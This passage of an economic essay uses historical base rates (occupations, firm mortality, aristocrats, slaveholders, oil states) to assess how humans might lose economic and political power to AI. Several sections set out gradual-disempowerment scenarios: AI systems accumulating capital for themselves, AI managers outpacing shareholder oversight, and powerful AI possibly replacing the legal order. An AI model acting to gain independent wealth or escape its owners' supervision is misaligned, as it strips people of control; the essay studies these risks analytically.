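Suppose machines had been able to do half of the new work since 1940 more cheaply than people. Based on the estimate for job titles, 30 percent of the jobs that existed in 2018 would have been missing if nothing else had changed. Many of the people affected would have found other work, probably by accepting lower wages, so the result might have looked more like the handloom weavers' decline than like mass unemployment.

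The 271 occupations in Bessen's study all faced the same few technologies, none of which could do most human work. They are therefore not 271 separate tests of whether machines can replace people. Like the record of horses before the engine, they are weak evidence of how people would fare against a technology that could do most of their work.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued in February 2026 that AI will usually be better at collaborating with experts than at replacing them. Conversable Economist quotes their reasoning that a system working alone must be almost flawless, since nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that made up figures, while a system that helps an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes. This argument is strong while AI makes frequent mistakes that people can catch, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. The three economists also worry that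 firms have too much incentive to use AI to replace workers.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published evidence that AI has not yet raised unemployment. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, compared workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks with workers in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among the more exposed workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). The overall US unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and McCrory does not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year.

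His explanation resembles Bessen's distinction between automating tasks and automating whole occupations. No job in the US government's database of occupations has all of its tasks handled by Claude, and people who know more about a subject get better results from Claude.

These findings conflict with warnings from Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg thinks McCrory's data undermine the size and timing of that forecast. The data count against the early end of the forecast, but its five-year period doesn't end until 2030.

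The evidence on young workers is less reassuring. McCrory himself notes that firms have been hiring fewer of them in highly exposed jobs over the past year. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their Stanford study of this group in *No Widespread Displacement*. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they did not find the same for workers in general.

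Both findings can be true, because unemployment rates by occupation are a poor measure of hiring. US statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who has never had a job is not counted in any occupation, so a firm that stops hiring junior accountants does not raise the unemployment rate for accountants. Fewer openings for beginners would also be an early sign of a shrinking occupation, as they were for telephone operators.

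The women who could no longer become telephone operators mostly found other jobs, and today's graduates may do the same. The employment gap in jobs exposed to AI doesn't show how many of the missing workers are unemployed, how many have gone into other occupations, or what they earn there.

The economist Jason Furman suspects that AI can already do much of the work that beginners are hired for. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he recalls analysing data and writing memos and reports as a junior member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton. He believes AI could do 95 percent of that job under the direction of senior staff. He later chaired the council, and thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did then.

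Furman thinks senior people are safer because of the work they do, not because they are cleverer. The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) spends the day briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists, while junior staff mostly send written work by email. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, are probably safer than some senior CEA economists because they spend more time running meetings and building coalitions. Furman's estimate is based on memory and his own experiments with AI, and many of his former colleagues disagreed with it.

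If he is right, the usual comparison between generations may not hold. Young people who would once have become telephone operators could train for other occupations that still hired beginners. Furman learned to do the chair's job partly by doing the junior one. If AI takes over junior work in many professions at once, young people will have fewer places to gain the experience that senior jobs require.

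## How often firms are displaced, and what that shows

Firms disappear far more often than occupations do. Automation, obsolescence and falling demand eliminated 14 percent of the occupations in Bessen's study over 60 years, while half of all companies on North American stock markets disappear in about ten years. The company figure is too high to use as a base rate for displacement, because it includes many companies that no competitor had beaten.

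Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 listed companies that reported sales between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first appeared in the sales data and as dead when it stopped reporting. From these dates they estimated a half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of companies to die. Counting only the companies that had died by 2009 gives a half-life of 7 years, which is too short because it leaves out the survivors. Methods that include the survivors give half-lives of 10.5 to 11.9 years.

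Daepp and colleagues found that the death rate of companies was roughly the same at every age, apart from a dip in the first few years after listing. A company that had been listed for 40 years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one that had been listed for ten. Some earlier researchers had expected young companies to die more often because they lacked experience and business relationships, while others had expected old ones to die more often because they had become rigid, or too specialised for a changing market.

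If firms die at a constant rate, with a half-life of h years, a firm's chance of surviving t years is 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of 10 years, a firm has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving 10 years and a 1 in 32 chance of surviving 50.

| Estimate | Half-life | Survive 10 years | Survive 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only companies that died by 2009 | 7.0 years | 37% | 0.7% |
| Round figure | 10 years | 50% | 3% |
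| Constant death rate, survivors included | 11.9 years | 56% | 5% |
| Fitted curve that levels off | 10.5 years | 52% | 10% |

The last row comes from a curve that levels off because a few companies never die. British data fit a constant death rate better. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the 70 years after 1948, which implies a half-life of about 11 years. The curve that levels off would have predicted about 120.

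Large companies last longer. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a separate paper with a similar title, reports that 53 of the companies in Britain's FTSE 100 share index in 1984 were missing from it in 2021. That corresponds to a half-life of about 34 years, three times that of listed companies in general.

### Mergers and bankruptcies

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 percent of the deaths in the North American data, bankruptcies for only 4.5 percent, and liquidations for 3.5 percent. If these proportions stay the same over time, a half-life of 10 years gives a newly listed company the following chances.

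| Outcome | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Still reporting sales | 50% | 3% |
| Merged or acquired | 23% | 44% |
| Bankrupt or liquidated | 4% | 8% |
| Gone for another reason | 23% | 45% |

A forecaster could therefore cite the same data to say that 97 percent of companies die within 50 years or that 8 percent fail. The true failure rate is probably higher than 8 percent, because the last row consists mostly of companies that left the stock market or disappeared for reasons the database lists only as "other", and some of these may have been failing.

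A merger can also be a success for the company that disappears. Its shareholders receive money or shares in the buyer, and much of its business may continue under another name, but it always loses the power to make its own decisions. Merger, the most common way for a company to disappear, therefore resembles people losing influence more than losing their livelihoods or dying out.

None of these rates can apply directly to humanity. With a half-life of 10 years, the chance of surviving 200 years, or 20 half-lives, would be about one in a million. People have kept their place in the economy through more than 200 years of mechanisation, so their yearly risk of displacement must have been far lower than a company's. Firms are more useful as evidence of what happens after a strong new competitor arrives.

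### Incumbents facing a new technology

Macher and Richman (2004), in *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation*, review studies of technologies that broke with earlier ones. They report that new firms (entrants) beat established firms (incumbents) in most cases, despite having less money and experience. Incumbents had organised themselves around the old technology and its customers, and those habits made it hard for them to change.

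Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School offered the best-known explanation in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. What he called a disruptive innovation starts out worse than existing products by most customers' standards, but it appeals to a few customers whom the incumbents serve badly, and it improves quickly. A well-managed incumbent keeps listening to its best customers, who don't want the new product yet. By the time they do, the incumbent may be too late to catch up.

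In *Keep Calm and Manage Disruption* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), Joshua Gans gives an example from the computer industry. Minicomputers used 14-inch and 8-inch disk drives, and Control Data sold more of these than any other independent supplier. Minicomputer makers cared more about storage capacity than size, so they had little interest in the first 5.25-inch drives. Seagate and other entrants sold them for personal computers instead. In 1989 Seagate bought Control Data's disk drive business.

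In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had cited as disruptive innovation. They asked 79 industry experts whether each case had the four features the theory requires. The figures below come from Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) and a later first-hand account, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*.

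| Feature | Cases that had it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 of 77 (22%) |
| Incumbents were capable of responding | just over 60% |
| Incumbents floundered because of the innovation | just over 60% |
| All four | 7 of 77 (9%) |

Incumbents lost in 60 percent of cases, as the row above shows. The 9 percent should not be used as that rate, because it measures how often Christensen's explanation was right in every respect. Some of the cases that count against his theory also suggest that incumbents were in a worse position than he described. Christensen held that incumbents could have responded but chose not to, whereas in almost 40 percent of cases the experts thought the incumbents could not have responded, as with postal services and email.

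Sixty percent is probably too high for new technologies in general. Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases as examples of disruption, so technologies that never threatened anyone are missing. King and Baatartogtokh also counted a case as confirming the theory when experts disagreed about it. They told the experts that "floundered" could mean losing a significant share of the market, so some of these firms may have stayed in business for decades.

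Their conclusions were controversial too. Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman (2016) responded in separate essays. The first two disputed the conclusions, while Zuckerman asked whether both sides had overlooked the most important part of the theory.

### How typesetting firms survived

Typesetting firms faced three new technologies in about 25 years, and the leading incumbents survived all three. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, traced the industry from 1886, when Ottmar Mergenthaler invented the Linotype machine, to 1990. Until 1949, the only way to set type was to cast it in hot metal, and Mergenthaler Linotype, Intertype and Monotype dominated the industry. A photographic process then replaced hot metal. Machines using cathode ray tubes followed just over a decade later, and laser typesetting arrived in the mid-1970s.

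Almost every change in typesetting technology made much of the incumbents' technical skill useless, and they struggled to build good machines of the next kind. The entrants' machines performed better from the start, so incumbents faced a harder test than in the cases Christensen described, where entrants' products improved slowly. Yet entrants won a significant share of the market only in the change from metal type to photographic typesetting, and even then an incumbent, Intertype, was the first to sell a photographic machine.

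Gans explains that the entrants lacked fonts. Mergenthaler had more than 1,000 typefaces by 1900, and the hot-metal firms owned theirs outright. Newspapers and publishers wanted their pages to keep the same look, so a customer who used Helvetica had to buy from Mergenthaler, however good a rival's machine was. The fonts gave the firm time, sometimes several years, to catch up.

Economists use the term "specialised complementary asset" for something, like a font library, that a new technology needs to be useful to customers and that its inventor doesn't have. The fonts protected Mergenthaler because they kept their value when the technology changed and entrants could not easily match them. Tripsas concludes that judging the firms' chances only by their investment or technical ability would have been misleading.

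The fonts protected the firms that owned them, but not the typesetters who lost their work to desktop publishing. Mergenthaler's font library is still in use, although another company now owns it.

### Humanity as the incumbent

One way to apply these cases to AI is to treat humanity as the incumbent and AI as the entrant. The cases suggest that an incumbent facing a better competitor often loses ground, and that its chances depend heavily on whether it owns something the competitor needs.

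Human skill is a poor candidate for that asset if AI can learn it, since Mergenthaler's fonts would have been little use if rivals could easily have matched them. Ownership is a better candidate, because people own the land, the power stations and the companies that build AI, and at present an AI system can't use any of these without their permission. But this protects only owners, and only as long as the law upholds their claims.

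Owners can also buy the entrant, as many incumbents do. Seagate, threatened by Conner Peripherals' 3.5-inch drives, acquired the company. Gans and two colleagues studied more than 50 years of start-ups in speech recognition and found that entrants with a potentially disruptive technology were four times as likely as other entrants to begin as competitors and later cooperate with incumbents, for example by licensing their technology to them. Shareholders in AI companies are in a similar position to the incumbents in these deals, unlike people who have only labour to sell. Humanity also has no equivalent of a board of directors that could decide to make such a purchase.

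The comparison between firms and humanity is weakest on what happens after displacement. When a firm dissolves, its staff look for other work and its owners can invest whatever they have left in another business. Some of them suffer badly, as people in American factory towns did after 2001. But the economy as a whole can lose half its listed companies every decade without much harm, because other firms need the same people. Displaced workers would not have that option if AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, because they would face the same competitor wherever they applied.

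### Competition between firms

Competition between firms could also cause people to be displaced. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies that keep strict human oversight will probably fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, because AI will eventually make faster and better decisions about investment and supply chains. A manager who would rather keep people in charge may have to hand over control or lose the company.

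High turnover could quickly put AI in charge of most firms, even if no existing firm ever hands its decisions to AI. Suppose an AI-run firm replaces every firm that disappears. If firms have a half-life of 10 years, AI would run half of them after a decade and three-quarters after two. New firms also find it easier to hand decisions to AI because they have nothing to reorganise, unlike AT&T when it automated its switchboards.

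But turnover alone does not favor one kind of firm over another. If only half of new firms used AI to make their decisions, and both kinds disappeared equally often, the share of firms run by AI would reach 25 percent after ten years and never rise above 50 percent. AI-run firms would have to do better than the others to take over completely.

How quickly firms run by AI displace other firms depends greatly on the size of their advantage. Suppose they start with 1 percent of sales, and their sales grow 5 percent a year faster than those of other firms. They would need about 94 years to reach half of the market, but only 25 years if their sales grew 20 percent faster. Existing firms can speed up the shift to AI by copying these rivals, so competition may displace people long before it drives many firms out of business. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incentives, which are better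 evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its strength. While AI still makes expensive mistakes, firms that keep people to check its decisions may do better than firms that don't.

The pressure also depends on rules. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms that employ people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker earns 100 a day, the employer pays another 20 in contributions, and AI can do the same work for 110. The firm saves 10 by choosing AI, even though the worker's wage is lower than AI's price. Without the contributions, it would save 10 by keeping the worker.

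Rules can also discourage firms from replacing people with AI. If the law requires a person to approve every loan, all lenders bear the cost and none can undercut the rest by removing that person. Customers who insist on dealing with people have a similar effect. A firm that hands more work to AI than the law or its customers accept will lose business to more cautious rivals.

Such a rule protects people only in the markets it covers. A bank may be safe from foreign lenders that have no licence to operate in its country, but a manufacturer that exports most of its goods must compete with firms governed by other laws. Companies that would profit from removing the rule may also lobby against it.

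## Landowners and monarchs overtaken by new wealth

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the AI systems that replace them. In August 2025 the podcaster Rob Wiblin raised this with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If people own all the AI, Wiblin asked, won't all the profits go to them and make them richer than ever?

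Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy had been in a similar position before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed the new wealth. Kings, who had once owned everything and held absolute power, became figureheads with a small income.

### Britain's landowners and kings

British landowners gained some of the new industrial wealth. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his own mines, and other landowners collected coal royalties or rents from growing towns.

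Landowners' serious losses began in the 1870s, when railways and steamships started bringing cheap grain from North America. By 1894 the price of British wheat had more than halved. Tenants could not pay the old rents, and English farm rents fell by roughly a quarter. Families with debts lost a larger part of their income. Suppose an estate collected £10,000 a year in rent and owed £5,000 in interest and family allowances. A one-quarter fall in rent would halve the owner's income, from £5,000 to £2,500.

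Many families sold land, especially just after the First World War. Selling did not in itself make a family poorer, since the family could put the money into shares, but it ended the family's hold over a district and its tenants.

Landowners also lost political office. The Parliament Act of 1911 stopped the House of Lords from blocking money bills and let it delay most other bills for only about two years. Lord Salisbury, who retired in 1902, was the last prime minister to govern from the Lords, apart from Lord Home, who did so for a few days in 1963 before giving up his peerage. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the Lords. Wealth was only part of the reason for these losses, because Parliament had also given the vote to millions of working men in 1867 and 1884.

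The monarchy is a weaker example of owners missing a new source of wealth. A British monarch last refused to approve a bill in 1708, and George III gave up the income from the Crown lands in 1760 in return for a fixed annual payment. Both events came before most factories were built. Monarchs lost power mainly to a Parliament that controlled the taxes they needed.

### The samurai

Japan's hereditary warriors, the samurai, lost their position within about ten years. Most of them lived on stipends from their lords, not on land of their own. The government that came to power in 1868 took over paying the stipends, began taxing them in 1873, and in 1876 converted them into bonds that gave most samurai a much smaller income. In 1877 it defeated a large samurai rebellion with an army that included many conscripted commoners.

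Many individual samurai still did well. The officials who ended the stipends were mostly samurai, and other samurai became civil servants, police officers and teachers. Turchin argues that educated people who lose their prospects are dangerous to a government because they know how to organise. The samurai who rebelled in 1877 knew how to organise, but they lost.

A stipend was a promise from the state, which could cancel it. People living on public payments funded by taxes on AI would be in a similar position. British landowners, by contrast, kept legal title to their estates, although the estates lost value.

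### How owners can fall behind

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, draws the fullest analogy between the aristocracy and humans facing AI. Beren assumes a slow, peaceful transition in which people own all the capital at the start, and argues that they would still lose most of their economic power.

Before industrialization, capital was mostly land, but the highest returns later moved to factories, railways and mines. Landowners could in principle have bought a share of everything, as investors in index funds try to do now. But much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Many industrialists started with one factory and a small loan and used their profits to expand.

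Owners also cannot charge what their property is worth to each user unless they know how the user will profit from it. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. Suppose a field earns a farmer £100 above his costs and living expenses, and the landlord charges £95. A manufacturer who wants the field for a factory could earn £500 from it. The landlord knows little about manufacturing and has to compete with other landlords, so he might get £120, and the manufacturer keeps £380. Beren expects independent AI systems to build up their own capital in this way, even if people own everything the systems start with.

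Small losses of this kind would compound. Suppose the original owners start with all the wealth. Each time the economy doubles, they receive new wealth in proportion to what they already hold, minus a fraction *f* of that new wealth, which goes to newcomers. After *n* doublings, their share of all wealth is (1 − *f*/2)ⁿ, and their own wealth is (2 − *f*)ⁿ times its starting value. Ten doublings make the economy about 1,000 times larger.

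| Fraction lost to newcomers | Owners' share after ten doublings | Owners' wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 |
| 10% | 60% | 613 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 |
| 90% | 0.25% | 2.6 |

Beren thinks that incumbents probably capture less than half of new value, in the Industrial Revolution and today. With a loss of 50 percent, the original owners would be 58 times richer once the economy had grown 1,000 times larger, but they would own less than 6 percent of it. Beren also calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" for them to keep control without capturing everything. That is true eventually, but with a loss of only 1 percent, they would still own nearly all of an economy that size.

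The table assumes that owners reinvest their income and that their old property keeps its value. But farmland lost value after the 1870s, so landowners could become poorer in absolute terms. Duvenaud believes they became slightly poorer.

Beren adds that owners may lose control before they lose ownership. Shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers, who know far more about the company and have more reason to care about its details. Supervision would be even harder if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than any shareholder could follow.

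Some writers instead expect AI to preserve existing fortunes. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay arguing that once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can rise by working or founding a business. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, it argues, all fortunes grow at the same rate and today's inequality lasts forever. The essay's forum version, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, stresses that inequality between people is a lesser concern than society having less reason to care about people in general.

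Which of the two predictions holds depends on who supplies the scarce skills. Beren notes that few people in the Industrial Revolution had the skills to run a factory, while many landowners had sites, so the industrialists could keep most of the gains. If AI supplies those skills and works for whoever owns it, existing owners keep the gains, but if AI systems act for themselves, they take the industrialists' place and could keep most of the gains.

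### How long elite families stay on top

Much of the best evidence on what happened to elite families comes from surnames. In *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, Clark and Cummins (2014) selected rare surnames, each with no more than 500 holders in the 1881 census, that appeared among students at Oxford and Cambridge between 1800 and 1829. Because the names were rare, many people who shared one were probably related. Clark and Cummins then compared how common the names were among later students with how common they were in the general population.

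| Years | Share of students | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830–59 | 11.9% | 1.2% | 10.0 |
| 1890–1919 | 5.2% | 1.1% | 4.7 |
| 1950–79 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| 1980–2009 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.6 |

Five generations later, people with these names were still 60 percent more likely than average to attend. Clark and Cummins estimate that a family's underlying status passes from one generation to the next with a correlation of 0.73, so its distance from the average halves about every 65 years. Direct comparisons of parents and children usually give correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, which would erase most of the advantage within two generations. Clark and Cummins explain the difference by arguing that a son may earn little through luck or choice and still pass on his family's advantages. Averaging over many people with the same surname evens out such cases.

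Clark and Cummins followed a separate group of surnames, based on place names, back to the Middle Ages and found no increase in social mobility during the Industrial Revolution, between 1760 and 1860. This counts against the idea that new wealth quickly pushed old elite families aside.

But the same table supports Beren on power. Families with the rare surnames filled 12 percent of places at the two universities in 1830–59 but 1.4 percent in 1980–2009. A family can stay well above average for two centuries while the group it belonged to loses nearly all its influence. University places are only a rough measure of power, though, and the students of 1800–29 included many sons of clergymen and merchants as well as landowners.

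Wealth persisted across generations about as strongly as education. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, measured the wealth at death of 18,869 people with rare surnames. An earlier version of the paper, with 21,618 people, gives more detail. People with the surnames that were richest in 1858–87 still had 3.6 times the average wealth in 1999–2011.

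The estimated elasticity of wealth between generations is 0.74 for surname groups and 0.43 for individual parents and children. At 0.74, if a group has 100 times the average wealth, the next generation can expect about 30 times the average (100^0.74) and the fourth generation after it about 4 times. At 0.43, the next generation could expect about 7 times the average and the fourth barely more than the average.

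The earliest valuations behind these figures left out land, so a family with a large estate and little money could look poor in 1858.

### Slaveholding families after 1865

Slaveholders in the American South lost legal ownership of people all at once. Enslaved people had made up about half of the region's recorded wealth. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 percent at the median and 75 percent at the 90th percentile.

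*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. It uses linked census records to follow about 200,000 household heads to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. Families that had owned more slaves lost more wealth, but their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900 and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

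They caught up with other rich Southerners, who had also lost heavily. By 1870, every group of Southerners was at least 50 percent poorer than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, according to Ager and colleagues' 2019 working paper. About a quarter of that gap remained for the sons and a tenth for the grandsons. The 1900 census did not record wealth either, so the researchers estimated it from each son's occupation and county.

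Historians had disagreed about these families for decades. C. Vann Woodward believed the war had ruined the old ruling class, and cited a study of 254 Southern industrialists that traced about 80 percent of the new wealth to families without slaves. But 79 percent of white households had owned no slaves, so the figure is close to what we would expect if slaveholding had made no difference. Jonathan Wiener followed more than 200 wealthy planters in western Alabama and found they were as likely to stay in the local elite after the war as before it.

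Slaveholders lost one asset but kept most of the others, including, in most cases, their land. They lobbied for laws that made it harder for freed people to leave for better pay. Their sons married into other former slaveholding families, especially ones that had lost less. Ager and colleagues think such connections explain the recovery better than inherited business skills do. The case shows that an elite can survive losing its main asset if it keeps its land, allies and influence over the law. It is less reassuring about an elite that loses all of these together.

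### The argument about the heirs

Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the aristocracy had lost. One objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Another replied that this counts only today's titled British families and leaves out most of the landowning class that once lived on rents. Nobles made up perhaps 3 to 4 million of the 170 to 190 million people in eighteenth-century Europe, or about 2 percent. The same reader calculated that if even 0.1 percent of people in the United Kingdom still lived as the landowning class had, there would be about 68,000 of them.

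A third view was that land still matters. About 7 percent of American income tax returns include rental income, and the reader who cited this figure guessed that more than 1 percent of Americans could live on rents from land. The readers had no figures on what became of aristocrats in general. The closest evidence is the surname studies, which support both sides because the descendants stayed richer than average but lost most of their lead.

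The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepted most of Beren's forecast but disputed that it was bad news. He argued that aristocrats were individuals, not a class with a single interest. They might have kept their dominance for a few more decades by holding back industry, but many gained from the new economy and some became industrialists. Their decline was often peaceful and left many of them comfortable, while most other people became much better off. He thinks a gradual loss of human power to AI could go the same way, and that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, as our children do.

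One reader asked whether Barnett was surrendering in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, whether he would give the reader all his belongings. The reader also doubted that AI systems would care about people in return. Barnett's answer to such worries is that each person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law protects them.

That protection was fairly reliable for British landowners partly because the industrialists who overtook them also owned property and wanted the courts to defend it. AI systems that owned property might have the same reason to uphold the law, but the law currently gives them no property rights. Another reader suspected that very powerful AI would replace the system if it disliked the results.

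Another objection accepts the history but denies that it applies to AI. If people can build AI that faithfully serves its owners and is as capable as any rival, the owners need not fall behind. They would be like aristocrats in 1800 who owned some share of the capital and also had the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Such aristocrats would have had no trouble understanding the factories or controlling the managers. This answers most of Beren's argument, but only for people who own such AI, and only while it remains loyal and competitive.

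Beren sees little commercial reason to build AI that pursues long-term goals independently of people, and would ban it. Some readers expected firms to want such systems because an employee who can carry out long-term plans is more valuable.

### Joining the new elite

Aristocrats could join the new economy by marrying into industrial families, sitting on company boards or sending their children into banking and the law. The newly rich often wanted their land, titles and connections. People may not have a similar way in with AI, because an AI system would have no obvious use for a human title or a marriage, though it might want land.

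The studies of elite families also suggest that property was not their main protection. Clark and Cummins credit family culture, social connections and genes. The top rate of British inheritance tax rose from about 4 percent for people who died in 1858–87 to an average of 69 percent for those who died in 1960–93, but wealthy families did not fall towards the average any faster. Slaveholders' sons likewise recovered after their fathers lost much of the wealth the sons might have inherited. But education and connections help families because other people will pay for the work family members can do, and both would be worth much less if AI could do that work more cheaply.

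When landowners' share of wealth fell during the Industrial Revolution, other people's share rose, and the country as a whole became richer. If AI systems owned the new wealth themselves, there would be no human winners to offset a fall in humanity's share, although people might still become much richer in absolute terms. Beren expects them to, just as a minor rich person with a country house probably lives better today than a powerful lord did centuries ago.

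Duvenaud also thinks life could be comfortable for a long time. He worries about a later stage, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce again. A family living in luxury on one acre might then seem selfish to a government that could use the same acre to run millions of digital minds. He told Wiblin he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would eventually lose even a small rent, and called this one of the less certain parts of his argument.

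Even a small rent might be enough to live on if land and energy had not become too expensive, because growth could make up for a smaller share of income, as it could for wages. But ownership could be very unequal, and families that own little now would receive little of the rent unless governments redistributed it.

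## Populations whose work or military service the state could do without

People without work could collect rent or public payments only as long as the government upheld their claims, so they would depend on the state's reasons for looking after them. Turchin argues that social power determines who suffers when technology changes. Horses had no such power, and their disappearance barely registered in American politics, whereas displaced people can vote, strike and revolt.

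Strikes and revolts become harder to win when a state needs people less. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers. A revolt often succeeds because soldiers change sides, as the Petrograd garrison did in February 1917, and a government with automated weapons would need fewer soldiers. Turchin nevertheless expects AI to make revolts more likely. He worries most about lawyers who cannot find work, since lawyers have led many revolutions. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. But the lawyers he cites, from Robespierre to Castro, all fought governments that relied on human soldiers and officials.

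The right to vote might give people much less influence over a government that no longer needed their work, even though the right does not legally depend on having a job. Oil-dependent states are the closest modern test, because their governments can raise most of their money from an industry that employs few of their citizens.

### How oil money can weaken accountability

Early modern rulers in England and France had to bargain with their subjects over taxes, and many historians trace the demand for representation to that bargaining. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) explains how oil could remove the need to bargain. A government that sells oil can keep taxes low, so citizens have less reason to ask how it spends the money. It can buy off possible opponents and make businesses and associations depend on its favour. If people still protest, it can pay for more police and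 soldiers. Oil can also make a country rich without giving many people the education and specialised jobs that help them organise.

Some specialists doubt the argument about taxes. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but had not led to pressure for democracy.

Ross tested the general claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP and scored democracy from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, past scores and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One standard deviation more oil, a typical difference between countries, predicted a democracy score 0.49 points lower five years later. For a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of GDP, the predicted score was 1.5 points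 lower.

Exports of food and other farm products did not lower the score. Farming employs many people, and most of its income goes to private sellers, so this result fits the idea that governments become less accountable when they can raise money without relying on most of their citizens.

Taxes seemed to explain only a small part of oil's effect. When Ross added the share of government revenue that came from taxes such as those on sales, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. The influence of taxes also disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. Government spending accounted for about 7 percent of the oil effect and military spending for about 6 percent. These tests are crude, but they are a reason to be cautious about many people's expectation that AI will do harm mainly by reducing tax revenue from workers.

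### The dispute over the resource curse

Oil states might have been undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, which controls for lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, with some data going back to 1800. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Of 53 countries that depended on such resources, 8 became less democratic as their resource income grew, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

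Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They exactly reproduced the main finding that an extra $1,000 of oil income per person went with a rise of about 0.06 points a year on a 100-point democracy scale. But they objected that studying only resource-rich countries cannot show what effect the resources had. Many oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster.

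Andersen and Ross also objected that most of the 200 years came before governments had much oil money. Mexico became the first country to produce $100 worth of oil per person in 1918, and until the late 1960s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then increased their share by renegotiating contracts or seizing the companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments were receiving 98 percent of the profits by 1974, up from half in the early 1960s. The table shows how often countries became democratic before and after this change.

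| Period | Yearly chance, under $100 of oil per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

If its yearly chance of becoming democratic had stayed the same for the 22 years after 1980, an authoritarian state with little or no oil would have had a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic in that time. The chance would have been 29 percent with more than $100 of oil per person and 15 percent with more than $500.

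These rates ignore other differences between countries. Andersen and Ross controlled for such differences and compared each country with its own past. They found that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered the democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect was assumed to begin after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it was assumed to begin after 1984. The estimated effect therefore depends heavily on a start date that the researchers had to choose. By their estimate, oil explains only about 3 percent of the changes in oil producers' scores after 1984. They also say they cannot prove that governments' control of the profits caused the change, because the records of nationalisation are too poor.

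Latin America is an exception to the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

The evidence for a resource curse since about 1980 is fairly good, but it mostly concerns people who already lacked political influence. Andersen and Ross cite studies finding that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. A forecaster who uses oil states to predict that voters will lose their influence to AI is therefore using a base rate for people failing to gain influence.

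### Norway and Saudi Arabia

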